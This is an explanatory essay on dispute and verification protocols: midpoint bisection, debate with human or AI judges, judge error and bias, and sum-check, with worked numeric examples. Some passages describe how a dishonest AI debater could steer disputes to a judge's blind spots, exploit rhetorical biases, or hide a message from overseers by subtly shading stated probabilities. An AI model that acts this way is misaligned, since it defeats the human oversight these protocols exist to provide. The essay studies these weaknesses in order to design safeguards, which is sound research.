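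In the 16-step example, the claimant says that the steps lead from 1 to 11. It gives 15 for step 8, the midpoint, which splits the claim into two halves, that 8 steps lead from 1 to 15 and that 8 more lead from 15 to 11. The challenger disputes the second half. The claimant gives 3 for step 12, and the challenger disputes the first half of what remains, that 4 steps lead from 15 to 3. The claimant gives 3 for step 10, and the challenger disputes that 2 steps lead from 3 to 3. Finally, the claimant gives 12 for step 11, and the challenger disputes that one step leads from 3 to 12. The judge computes that step and gets 10. The parties follow the same path as before, but the challenger reveals none of its own numbers.

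The challenger may still have computed its own answers. In TrueBit, Teutsch and Reitwießner have both sides privately compile the full record before the dispute, because a challenger can hardly spot a wrong machine state otherwise. In other fields, recognising a mistake takes much less work than producing the right answer. A reviewer can point to the clause that ruins a contract without drafting a better one, and it doesn't matter that a better one could take many forms. But the challenger has to find the error itself, since the judge has nothing to compare the claimant's answers with. A challenger that wrongly believed the number at step 8 was 8 would dispute the first half and lose here too.

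If the claimant loses, the judge knows that the claimant's answer lacks support, but not what the right answer is. *Refereed Learning* solves this by running the descent twice. The parties dispute the sum of a function's values at 2<sup>d</sup> points, too many for the judge to look up, using the same method as for the sum of the eight numbers. After d rounds, which is 40 for about a trillion points, one point is left and the judge looks it up. The parties then swap roles and repeat the descent, so that each has to defend its own total. An honest party can always defend its total and refute a false one, so the judge accepts the total that was successfully defended, after two look-ups in all.

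### One path against every check

Suppose the claimant has fixed every answer in a finite tree, and the challenger may go to any node and demand its step check. *The claimant then beats every possible challenger exactly when every step check in the tree would pass.*

The claimant beats every challenger exactly when every check would pass. If every check would pass, the claimant wins whichever path the challenger takes, because the dispute ends at a node whose check passes. If at least one node would fail its check, a challenger can win by following the path from the top of the tree to that node and demanding the check there.

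The same argument works as a formula. Let C(v) be 1 if the step check at node v passes and 0 if it fails. Let W(v) be 1 if the claimant beats every challenger in a dispute that starts at v, and 0 otherwise. At a leaf, W(v) = C(v). At a node with answers u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>k</sub> directly below it, the challenger can demand the check there or move to any of the k answers, so

W(v) = min(C(v), W(u<sub>1</sub>), …, W(u<sub>k</sub>)).

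Applying this to each W in turn, down to the leaves, gives the minimum of C over all nodes. Whole-tree verification computes this minimum by running every check. In a dispute, the judge runs only one check, and the best challenger ensures that it has the lowest value.

If every check passes, the top answer is true, because the leaves are right, the answers that follow from them are right, and so on upwards. A true top answer can still rest on faulty support, so a challenger facing a false top answer has an easier task than one that has to find any fault at all. It does not need to know where the failing node is. As long as it can tell right answers from wrong ones, it moves to a wrong answer directly below whenever there is one, and otherwise demands the check on the current answer. At each level, it has to judge only the few answers directly below.

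This strategy may not find a fault beneath a true answer. Suppose the claimant gives the correct total of 36 for the eight numbers and the correct half-sums of 17 and 19, but supports the 17 with sums of 10 and 7 instead of 11 and 6. A challenger that disputes only wrong answers accepts the total and both half-sums, so it never reaches the 10. To win, it would have to dispute the 17, which is correct. The missed fault matters only to someone who wants to know whether the whole calculation is sound, not just whether the total is right.

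### Where the conditions enter

The second half of the proof assumes that the node still fails when the challenger reaches it, so the answers have to be fixed before the dispute. If the claimant supplies the deeper answers during the dispute, no particular failing node exists at the start. The challenger then has to follow the wrong answers down, which works when the top answer is false.

The challenger must also be able to say that an answer does not follow from its parts. For example, a claimant might give the true half-sums, 17 and 19, but a total of 37. If the challenger could only choose a half, it would have to dispute a true sum, and every path from there could lead to a check that passes. A protocol can leave out this challenge if the judge checks at every level that the parts fit together, as in *Refereed Learning*, where the judge adds the two half-sums each time. The challenge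 is also unnecessary when a computation is split at its midpoint, because the two halves always fit. If 8 steps lead from 1 to 15 and another 8 lead from 15 to 11, then 16 steps lead from 1 to 11.

The equivalence is about every possible challenger, but a judge faces only one, and that challenger may be unable to find the failing node or have no reason to look. A later section covers faults that no challenger can feasibly locate, and another covers rewarding challengers for searching.

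Finally, the judge has to be right about the last step. The equivalence holds even if the judge makes consistent mistakes, since C(v) can stand for whatever verdict this judge would give. A judge who wrongly passes a certain kind of step would also pass it in whole-tree verification, but passing the checks would then no longer show that the answer is true. Wrongly rejecting a correct step is as damaging. If the judge would reject even one correct step among a million, a dishonest challenger can lead the dispute to that step and defeat an honest claimant. The next section covers judges whose verdicts vary from one occasion to another.

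### What the search costs the judge

The equivalence doesn't determine how much the judge has to read to reach the last step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer this with two theorems about a computation that takes T steps and can query an *oracle*, a source of answers that the parties can question but not look inside. The oracle stands for human judgement, a database or a sensor, and in these theorems it always gives the same answer to the same question. The notation O(…) gives a quantity up to a constant factor.

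**Theorem 5.1.** If the computation uses memory of size S, there is a protocol in which the honest party runs in time O(T log T), and the judge runs in time O(S log T) and asks the oracle O(1) questions.

The protocol is the midpoint descent from the example, with complete machine states in place of the numbers, and takes about log<sub>2</sub> T rounds.

An honest claimant runs the computation once and reports the true middle states, which pass whichever half the challenger chooses. If the claim is false, at least one of its halves is false, and an honest challenger can find a false half by running the machine from the start of the disputed part and from the reported middle state. The challenger runs at most T steps in the first round, half as many in the second, and so on, for a total of fewer than 2T. The judge reads about log T states of size S, for a total of O(S log T). The parties'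 time has an extra factor of log T because they have to track where in memory the machine is working.

The boxed protocol in the paper's appendix continues with the wrong half, so an implementation should follow the proof instead. In the 16-step example, the challenger would dispute steps 8 to 16, but the boxed protocol would move the dispute to steps 0 to 8. The claimant made no mistake in those steps, so the false answer would win.

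**Theorem 5.3.** If each question to the oracle has length l, there is a protocol with cross-examination in which the honest party needs time O(T log T), and the judge needs time O(l log T) and again asks the oracle O(1) questions.

In this protocol, the claimant first writes out the whole transcript, and the challenger then points to one entry to be checked. Every entry in a true transcript passes the check. A transcript that leads to a false result must contain an entry that does not follow from the earlier ones, and an honest challenger finds it by running the computation. The dispute takes one move, compared with log T rounds for the midpoint descent.

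An ordinary step depends on a few earlier entries, but a question to the oracle can depend on as many as l. Each entry has an address of about log T bits, so the judge reads O(l log T) bits to check the question. For example, suppose the transcript has 2<sup>20</sup> entries and the disputed step asks a person to assess a page of 2,000 characters. At 8 bits per character, the judge reads 16,000 bits and a 20-bit address for each, about 42 kilobytes in total. The midpoint descent required about 20 megabytes for a machine with a megabyte of memory.

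| | Midpoint descent | Pointing into a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Honest party's time | O(T log T) | O(T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(S log T) | O(l log T) |
| Judge's questions to the oracle | O(1) | O(1) |
| Choices the challenger makes | about log<sub>2</sub> T | one |

When the oracle is a person, the parties must predict every judgement the computation needs, and the person makes only the disputed one. Both protocols decide every case correctly, with c = 1 and s = 0, if the honest party predicts the oracle without error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overestimate AI systems, and they leave open whether roughly correct predictions would be enough.

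The claimant can also search for a solution without following prescribed steps. Under Theorem 7.1, it first states the solution, such as a plan with an argument for it, and the dispute is then about the computation that verifies the solution. The judge needs the same resources as in Theorem 5.3. A mistake during the search does no harm if the final solution is sound.

### Two halves or many parts

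A claimant can post more than one intermediate state per round. In TrueBit, the solver posts a fixed number c of machine states in each round, equally spaced over the disputed interval, and the challenger names the first wrong one. The search then takes log T / log c rounds instead of log<sub>2</sub> T.

The challenger must name the first wrong state, because naming a later one can lose the dispute. In the example with 16 steps, a four-way split shows the claimant's numbers at steps 4, 8, 12 and 16, which are 2, 15, 3 and 11. Both the 3 and the 11 are wrong. If the challenger names the 3, the dispute moves to steps 8 to 12, which contain the slip. If it names the 11, the dispute moves to steps 12 to 16, where the claimant correctly applied the rule to its wrong numbers, and the claimant wins. After the challenger names the 3, the claimant gives its numbers for steps 9, 10 and 11, and the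 challenger names step 11. This search takes two rounds instead of four, but the claimant gives six intermediate numbers instead of four.

*BitVMX* (Lerner, Amela and colleagues, 2024) uses splits of this kind to settle disputes on Bitcoin, whose built-in language is too limited for long programs. Splitting an interval into n parts takes n − 1 hashes, since the parties already have the two ends. Lerner and colleagues calculate that a search over 2<sup>32</sup> steps (about 4.3 billion) takes 32 rounds with two parts, 16 with four and 8 with sixteen. The other figures in the table follow from the same formula, with 32 bytes per hash.

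| Parts per round | Rounds | Hashes to read | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 1 kilobyte |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 1.5 kilobytes |
| 16 | 8 | 120 | 3.8 kilobytes |
| 256 | 4 | 1,020 | 33 kilobytes |
| 65,536 | 2 | 131,070 | 4.2 megabytes |

Splitting into two parts always requires the least reading, while splitting into more parts takes fewer rounds, so the best number depends on how burdensome reading and rounds are. On a public ledger, every round means posting new messages and waiting for the other side, so reading 120 hashes may be worthwhile if it saves 24 rounds. Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that the saving ends when the data for one round approaches what a block of the ledger can hold. If the judge has to read complete states, fewer parts are better. For the machine with a megabyte of memory, splitting into sixteen parts instead of two cuts the rounds from 20 to 5 but raises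 the reading from 20 megabytes to 75.

Agrawal and colleagues measured this trade-off for trace comparison, with one honest server and seven dishonest ones. They built Merkle trees in which each hash covers d hashes below it, and varied d. For ten years of history (about 3,650 daily committees), a d of around 100 gave the best balance between waiting time and data. Such a tree has two levels, compared with twelve for a binary tree. They also tried sending the hashes of all the committees in a plain list, so that the phone could look for the first difference itself. This took about as long as the search and required only three times as much data. So for a few thousand steps, the search gains little over a list. Its advantage grows with the length of the history, because the size of the list is proportional to that length, while the search grows only with its logarithm.

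### Searching backwards

So far, each step has depended only on the state just before it. But a program also reads values it stored long ago, and a judge may have no efficient way to look them up. Nehab and Teixeira's judge can check any stored value because the hash of each state covers the entire memory. Lerner and colleagues link the steps in a chain instead of building a tree over the memory. The hash for each step covers what the step wrote and the hash of the step before. For every value a step reads, the claimant must also state when the program last wrote it.

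Suppose the search has ended at step 900, and the claimant's hash for step 899 is correct. The program stored the value 7 at step 300, but the claimant says that it stored 5 and that step 900 read that 5. When the challenger demands the record of step 300, the claimant presents a false record with a false hash to support this claim.

The claimant's hash is now wrong at step 300 and right at step 899, so a wrong hash must turn into a right one somewhere in between. The parties repeat the search with right and wrong exchanged until they reach two neighbouring steps where this happens. Because each hash depends on the one before, a valid step can lead from a wrong hash to a right one only if the claimant has found a collision. Otherwise, the step fails its check. This would not hold without the chain, because in an ordinary computation a wrong state can lead to a right one without any further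 error, for instance if the next instruction overwrites the wrong value.

### One look-up to identify a liar

Sometimes the judge could carry out the whole procedure but cannot afford to gather the facts it requires. *Refereed Learning* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact. Testing a single prediction requires making and purifying the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope. The researcher can ask two parties who are able to find out the results, but one of them may lie.

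The paper's lemma on *refereed query delegation* shows that the researcher needs at most one test. Whenever the procedure requires a fact, the researcher asks both parties. If they give the same answer, the researcher uses it. The first time they differ, the researcher tests that fact, learns which party lied, and from then on uses only the other party's answers.

The outcome is the same as if the researcher had tested everything. One party is honest, so any answer that both give is true. At the first disagreement, the test reveals which party is honest, and the researcher takes all later answers from that party. For a procedure that needs q facts, with questions and answers of at most λ bits, the parties have to send up to 2λq additional bits, or 16 kilobytes for 1,000 facts and 64 bits. The tests still have to be done, because each party has to find out all 1,000 facts.

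The lemma applies only to an oracle that always gives the same answer. If a laboratory test can give a different result each time, two honest parties may disagree, and the judge would use a further test to label one of them a liar. The judge also concludes much more from one check here than in a descent. When the judge computed 3·3 + 1 = 10, the result showed that a particular step was wrong. Here, after one false answer, the judge trusts everything the other party will say. If an honest party made a single mistake, the judge would trust the liar for the rest of the procedure.

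A party that only wants to win could exploit this by telling the truth until its rival is caught and lying afterwards. *Refereed Learning* suggests adding a second test for parties that compete in this way. At the end, the researcher asks the discredited party to point out a false answer from the winner, and tests that answer. The researcher does not have to trust the discredited party, because the test shows whether its objection is right.

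## Judging the last step and reading the verdict

In the 16-step example, the search ended at the claim that the number 3 at step 10 leads to 12 at step 11. To settle a claim like this, the judge needs:

- the state before the step, on which the parties agree
- the disputed result
- the rule for the step
- proof that the inputs are the ones the claimant committed to

A claimant who could tamper with any of these could get a false step past the judge. The rule x → 3x + 1 mod 17 turns 3 into 10 and 15 into 12, so the claimant would win if it could pass off 15 as the number at step 10, or if it could change the rule to 3x + 3, which turns 3 into 12.

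When the state is a computer's memory, the judge works from a hash of that memory and a log of what the disputed instruction reads and writes. In Nehab and Teixeira's system, the judge also computes the address the instruction must read and rejects the log if it gives a different one. Otherwise, a party could present a genuine value from the wrong address, with a valid Merkle path.

If the judge is a person, the rule may be a question, such as whether a clause allows a tenant to leave after a year. The inputs are then the clause and the definitions it relies on. When an answer depends on several others, the rule must also specify how to combine them. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the parties agree on this before the debate. For example, the answer might be yes if all the answers below it are yes, or if most of them are. People must be able to verify easily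 that the rule suits the claim, even if this excludes some correct arguments that are hard to verify.

### A judge who errs at random

Suppose a judge gets any step wrong 2 percent of the time, independently of the step and of earlier mistakes. A dispute between capable parties ends with one check, so the verdict is wrong 2 percent of the time. If the same judge checked every node of a correct tree with 1,000 nodes, they would reject about 20 correct steps. The chance of rejecting none is 0.98<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 600 million. For this judge, following one dispute is more reliable than checking the whole tree, and it takes one check instead of 1,000.

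More judges can reduce the error. If seven people judge each of the 1,000 steps independently and the majority decides, the chance of any false alarm falls to about 0.5 percent, but this takes 7,000 judgements. In a dispute, the majority of three people judging the one disputed step would be wrong about 0.12 percent of the time.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse this trade-off for a person who questions a single language model. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly 98 percent of the time, a true claim has about a 90 percent chance of surviving 5 checks and about a 50 percent chance of surviving 34.

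### A judge with blind spots

Human judges rarely err equally often on every step, and the parties choose which step the judge sees. One judge might err 2 percent of the time on every step, while another judges 999 of 1,000 steps perfectly and always gets the remaining one wrong. The second judge's average error rate is only 0.1 percent, but a dishonest party that knows which step the judge gets wrong can take every dispute there and win every time. Against the best dishonest party, the chance of a wrong verdict is the judge's highest error rate at any step that party can reach.

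A dishonest challenger can reach any step that the honest claimant has written. A dishonest claimant has more freedom, because it writes the tree and can invent a step to fit the judge's blind spot. Honest trees might never contain such a step, so tests on ordinary questions could miss the weakness. The claimant need not intend to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation during training concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

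In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent trained through debate is safe. They expect the judge's random errors to cancel out during training, but not the systematic ones. Because a model would stand in for the human judges, the developer would have to limit both the humans' errors and the model's errors in imitating them. Trial debates on questions with known answers could help measure the humans' errors. But it is unclear how low the error rate has to be, or whether results from mathematics would carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify.

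UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule for a judge who is wrong about a small fraction ε of questions when nobody knows which ones. The challenger may label up to a fraction ε of questions unreliable and replace the judge's answers to them with its own. If both parties have unlimited computing power, the claimant can then win exactly when it has an argument that holds no matter which questions, up to that fraction, the judge gets wrong.

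The difficulty is deciding what ε is a fraction of. A judge may be wrong about only 0.1 percent of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer most of their disputes to those questions. The rule can also give the challenger too much power. Out of a million possible questions, the challenger could mark 1,000, which might include every question relevant to a particular contract. A reader raised a similar objection, and another comment asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply suggested comparing the judge with teams of experts who have more time. Another option was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly.

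In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can exploit human weaknesses. They used language models to write debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an appeal to first impressions. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose between the two suspects. On average, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Speaking order had a larger effect. People were right 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second.

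Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so their result does not measure the effect of typical rhetoric. However, a debater trained to win would also keep the manipulations that work. The participants had to weigh a whole case, which leaves more room for rhetoric than adding two numbers does. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This doesn't prove that the focus helped, but it is a reason to test disputes that end at a concrete piece of evidence.

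A judge may also favour a party they already trust. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people who researched a language model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The experiment did not involve a debate, but it suggests that the judge should not know which answer the trusted model prefers.

Replacing people with AI judges does not reliably solve the problem. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85 to 79 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

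### When people disagree about a step

Competent people disagree on some questions, so a judge cannot call a yes or a no wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have the claimant state how likely a person is to say yes. That number can be right or wrong, and the judge can test it by asking many people.

Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan is to find studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement. For a particular study, the claimant says that a person would find a clear flaw with probability 3/4. The protocol then works as follows:

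1. The claimant states the probability of a yes, given the earlier answers on which the question depends.
2. Each party supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop the whole part. For example, 0.83 and 0.46 make 1.29, which leaves 0.29.
3. If the result is no larger than the stated probability, they record a yes, and otherwise a no. Since 0.29 is less than 0.75, they record a yes and discard the study.
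4. The challenger can stop the debate and dispute the stated probability. If it does not, the parties move on to the next step.
5. If the challenger stops the debate, the judge samples many human answers to the disputed question. The claimant loses if the share of yes answers differs from the stated probability by at least a set tolerance, and wins otherwise. If the challenger never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides it.

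As long as one party picks its number at random, the result of step 2 is also random, so neither party can steer the answers. If the claimant drew the number alone, it could state the correct probability every time and still record whichever answers it wanted.

The claimant can still misstate each probability by less than the tolerance. The harm this does depends on the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a procedure *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probability of a yes by at most δ on every question changes the probability of a final yes by at most K·δ.

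Suppose a procedure picks one of 1,000 questions at random and returns a person's answer. K is then 1, because changing the chance of a yes by one percentage point on every question changes the chance of a final yes by one point. If the procedure instead returns yes only when all 1,000 answers are yes, K is 1,000. Lowering the chance of each yes from 100 to 99.9 percent then lowers the chance of a final yes from 100 to 37 percent. Whole-tree verification works the same way, because a single failed check rejects the tree.

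A majority vote lies between these extremes. With 99 voters who are each equally likely to say yes or no, K is about 8, so raising each voter's chance of saying yes by one percentage point raises the chance of a yes majority from 50 to about 58 percent. Li and colleagues advise being suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and could fail if one of them changed. If a claim needs the support of most of 99 papers and has 50, one misjudged paper overturns it, but if it has 66, overturning it takes 17 misjudged papers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest making procedures less fragile by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

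**Theorem 6.2.** Suppose a K-Lipschitz procedure takes T steps, makes queries of length l, and is correct with probability above 2/3. Then there is a protocol with cross-examination in which the honest party needs time O(K²T log T), and the judge needs time O(K² + l log T) and makes O(K²) queries. The protocol has completeness c = 3/5 and soundness s = 2/5.

The proof sets d to 150K, rounded up, and the judge's tolerance to 1/(4d). With enough samples, the judge's and the honest party's estimates are almost always within 1/(8d) of the true probability. An honest claimant's number therefore differs from the judge's by less than 1/(4d), so the claimant wins if the challenger wrongly stops the debate. An honest challenger stops the debate when its own estimate differs from the claimant's by at least 1/(2d). The claimant's number is then at least 3/(8d) from the true probability and at least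 1/(4d) from the judge's estimate, so the claimant loses.

Any shading that the honest challenger lets pass is thus smaller than 1/d. The recorded answers are ones that slightly different people might have given, and the Lipschitz condition limits the effect on the final probability to K/d, which is at most 1/150, however many steps the claimant shades.

For K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600. If the claimant says 75 percent in the caffeine example, the share of people who find a clear flaw must lie between about 74.83 and 75.17 percent. To measure it this precisely, the judge takes

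r = 192·d²·ln 100 = 192 · 22,500 · 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million samples.

Asking 20 million people about one study is impractical, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not tune the constants that give this number. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same accuracy with 32·d²·ln 100 samples, or about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean with different constants, and they recommend trusting the Lean version's constants if in doubt.

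The theorem shows that the number of samples depends on K and not on T. The judge's work grows with K², so it grows more slowly than the full procedure's only if K grows more slowly than √T. With the printed constants, even when K = 1, the judge saves questions only if the full procedure has to ask more than 20 million. The guarantee for a single debate is also weak enough that the judge may have to take the majority of about 130 debates to be right 99 percent of the time.

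The protocol treats people's answers as the standard of truth, so if three quarters of them share a misconception, the correct number to state is 3/4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when people are wrong about some of the questions.

### What each outcome shows

| How the dispute ends | What the judge learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed step fails its check | this argument contains an error | whether its conclusion is true for other reasons |
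| The disputed step passes | this objection was wrong | whether another step is faulty |
| The challenger does not object | this challenger offered no fault | whether it looked, and whether the judge would have recognised one |
| A party misses a deadline | it did not respond in time | whether its claim was right |
| Nobody stops a debate about probabilities | how one random run ended | whether other runs would end the same way |

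A claimant can even lose by understating its case. Suppose it says 75 percent of people would find a clear flaw in the caffeine study, and 90 percent do. It loses because its number was wrong, even though the case for discarding the study is stronger than it claimed.

A claim's survival is stronger evidence that it is true when the challenger is better at exposing false claims. Suppose half of all claims are false, true claims always survive, and the challenger exposes 90 percent of the false ones. For every 100 true claims that survive, 10 false ones do too, so a surviving claim has about a 91 percent chance of being true. If the challenger exposes only 20 percent of false claims, this falls to about 56 percent. Faults that the judge would not accept count as unexposed here, even if the challenger knows about them, and a challenger rewarded only for winning has no reason to point them out.

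### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

Even when the verdict is correct, the parties can partly choose what else the judge learns. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The claimant can win with evidence that shows the bridge is unsafe and also suggests that neglected maintenance is the cause. The judge may then form a view about the cause, even though nobody debated it.

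The paper studies this freedom in the protocol with stated probabilities. The claimant has a hidden one-bit message and raises or lowers each stated probability by a small amount Δ depending on the message. If Δ is less than 1/(16d), the claimant's chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the chance that the procedure itself would end in yes. For d = 150, this allows a Δ of up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

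A shift this small reveals almost nothing in a single answer. But if the answers are uncertain enough, the information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T over T steps, until the record reveals a substantial part of the message. With Δ close to 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. An honest challenger who checks each probability separately would have no reason to stop the debate.

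The paper's partial remedy is to let the challenger also dispute the average deviation over the last W steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but leaves a constant shift in place. A claimant that shifts every probability by 1/(d√W) or more then wins with probability at most 1/150. With d = 150 and W = 10,000, that threshold is 1/15,000. A claimant can still use smaller shifts, but Δ²T then takes at least 225 million steps to reach 1. The drawback is that the judge has to examine a window of steps instead of one.

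This check works on numbers, but a debater can also mislead by choosing what to include and emphasize. Buhl and colleagues point out that debating whether a research paper contains untrue claims may miss statements that are true but misleading. They propose also debating the AI system's actions while it prepares the paper. This helps somewhat, but choices that each look harmless could still add up to a harmful result.

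## Checking without an opponent

In the 16-step example, the challenger chose between two halves four times, and each choice brought the dispute closer to the claimant's mistake at step 11. With 1,024 steps, the challenger would choose ten times. Without a challenger, the judge needs another way to make these choices.

### Choosing halves at random

In the simplest method, the claimant gives the state at the midpoint of the computation and the judge tosses a coin to decide which half to examine. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step remains, which the judge checks. Rothblum (2026), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*, calls this procedure cut-and-choose and starts from it because it requires little computation and communication. An honest claimant essentially just runs the computation. If the computation takes T steps and each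 state fills S bits of memory, the parties exchange only about S · log<sub>2</sub> T bits.

The trouble is that it rarely catches anyone. If the claim about an interval is false, at least one of its halves is false too, so the coin picks a false half with probability at least 1/2. After log<sub>2</sub> T rounds, the judge ends at a false step with probability at least

(1/2)<sup>log<sub>2</sub> T</sup> = 1/T.

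A cheating claimant can keep the probability of being caught at exactly 1/T by making only one mistake. Whenever the judge splits an interval that contains the mistake, the claim about one of the two halves is true. Once the coin picks that half, the claimant can tell the truth and pass the final check.

In the 16-step example, the judge reaches step 11 only if all four tosses come out right, which happens one time in 16. With 1,024 steps, the chance is about 0.1 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the mistake, the judge needs about 3,070 runs, found by solving (1 − 1/1024)<sup>N</sup> = 0.05 for N. That is about three times as many checks as whole-tree verification, which would catch the mistake with certainty, while a judge with a capable challenger needs only one check.

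Random checks work much better when a false result requires many faulty steps. If a tenth of all steps are faulty, 29 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding one, however long the computation is. The more successful substitutes for a challenger therefore either spread an error over many places or apply only to computations in which a few errors cannot change the result.

Rothblum's own protocol improves on the coin toss. The claimant sends a table of intermediate states, which divides the computation into many segments. The parties then turn the claim about all the segments into a new claim about at most half of them. The judge's random choices influence which segments remain, but a false claim almost always leads to another false claim. Rothblum calls this a *honing protocol*, and the parties repeat it until the judge can check what is left.

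The result assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers often regard this as the minimal assumption for their field. Rothblum proves that, under this assumption, a single claimant can convince a judge of the result of any computation with limited memory, with a negligible chance that the judge accepts a false result. The judge's work is proportional to the sum of S and the input length, multiplied by a factor polynomial in log T and the security level. The claimant's work is polynomial in T.

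Theorists call such a protocol an *argument*, as opposed to a proof, because it holds only against cheaters with limited computing power. Joe Kilian's earlier argument, from 1992, relies on a stronger assumption, that there are hash functions for which nobody can find collisions, but its judge's work does not grow with the amount of memory the computation uses. Rothblum also gives a protocol that holds against unlimited computing power, but the work it requires grows with S · exp(O(√log T)), where the exponential factor grows faster than any power of log T but more slowly than any power of T.

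### Blending the two halves

In the *sum-check protocol*, the judge also chooses at random, but from many more than two options. The example below returns to the dispute over the eight numbers 3, 8, 5, 1, 7, 2, 6 and 4. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

We label the numbers with three binary digits, so that f(0,0,0) = 3, f(0,0,1) = 8, and so on up to f(1,1,1) = 4. Exactly one formula gives these eight values and is linear in each of its three variables. Setting the first variable to 0 gives the first four numbers, and setting it to 1 gives the last four. Setting it to 5 gives four blends of the two halves. The first numbers of the two halves, 3 and 7, combine to give 3 + 5 · (7 − 3) = 23. Modulo 101, the other three blends are 79, 10 and 16, and all four add up to 27.

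The claimant again says that the total is 37 and reports half-sums of 17 and 20. Only the second half-sum is false, so a judge who tossed a coin to choose which half to check would miss the lie half of the time. In sum-check, the judge instead picks a random whole number x from 0 to 100 and asks about the blend of the two halves at x. The claimant's half-sums imply that this blend sums to 17 + 3x, but the true sum is 17 + 2x. The two are equal only at x = 0, so the claimant escapes with probability 1/101 instead of 1/2. Other false half-sums would not improve its chances, because two different straight lines meet in at most one point.

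Suppose the judge picks 5. The claimant now has to defend a sum of 32 for four numbers that really add up to 27. The parties treat these four numbers in the same way, and then the two that remain:

| Round | Claimant's half-sums | Judge's random number | Sum the claimant must defend next | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 and 20 | 5 | 32 | 27 |
| 2 | 1 and 31 | 3 | 91 | 76 |
| 3 | 85 and 6 | 10 | 2 | 54 |

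The claimant's half-sums add up correctly in every round, so it passes each of those checks. At the end, the judge computes f(5,3,10), gets 54 instead of 2, and rejects the claim. The claimant's chance of escaping detection was at most 3/101, or about 3 percent. With three coin tosses, it would have been 7/8.

The general protocol, as MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) sets it out, concerns a polynomial f with n variables, each of degree at most d, over a field of p elements. A field is a set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the remainders modulo a prime p. The claimant states the sum of f over all 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of zeros and ones. Then:

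1. The claimant sends a polynomial g in one variable, which should be the sum of f over all the other variables.
2. The judge checks that g has degree at most d and that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed sum.
3. The judge picks a random field element t. The claimant must now defend g(t) as the sum of f with its first variable fixed at t.
4. They repeat this for each remaining variable. When all n variables have values, the judge computes f at that point and compares the result with the claimant's last value.

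If the claimed sum is false, any g that passes step 2 differs from the true polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d points, so a false claim becomes true in each round with probability at most d/p. Over n rounds, the judge accepts a false sum with probability at most nd/p. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, states the bound for variables of different degrees, replacing nd with the sum of the degrees.

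For example, with 20 variables of degree 3 and the prime p = 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, the sum has about a million terms and the error probability is at most 60/p, or about 3 in 10<sup>17</sup>. A single random descent over as many terms would miss a lone mistake more than 99.9999 percent of the time.

For the last step, computing f(5,3,10), the judge needed all eight numbers, so adding them up would have been easier. Sum-check saves the judge work when f has a short formula, as it does when the values come from a program or circuit that the judge has. MIT's notes describe a protocol built from sum-check in which the judge's work grows with the depth of a circuit instead of its size. Adi Shamir had earlier used sum-check to show that a single claimant can prove anything in PSPACE, the class that debate reaches with two parties, though Shamir's claimant may need exponential time.

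### Questions that only a person can answer

If one claimant can reach PSPACE, an opponent seems unnecessary. But sum-check breaks down when the computation depends on human judgement.

Suppose a contract has 1,024 passages and f gives a lawyer's verdict on each, 1 for sound and 0 for faulty. The judge's first random number might again be 5, which calls for minus four times the verdict on passage 1 plus five times the verdict on passage 513. The judge can ask the lawyer about either passage, but no single passage corresponds to this combination. After ten rounds, the last value is a weighted sum of all 1,024 verdicts, so in general the judge would need every one of them.

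In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues extend the method to sums that are only approximately right, which helps with computer rounding errors. Their version still requires a polynomial of low degree, so it does not help with the lawyer.

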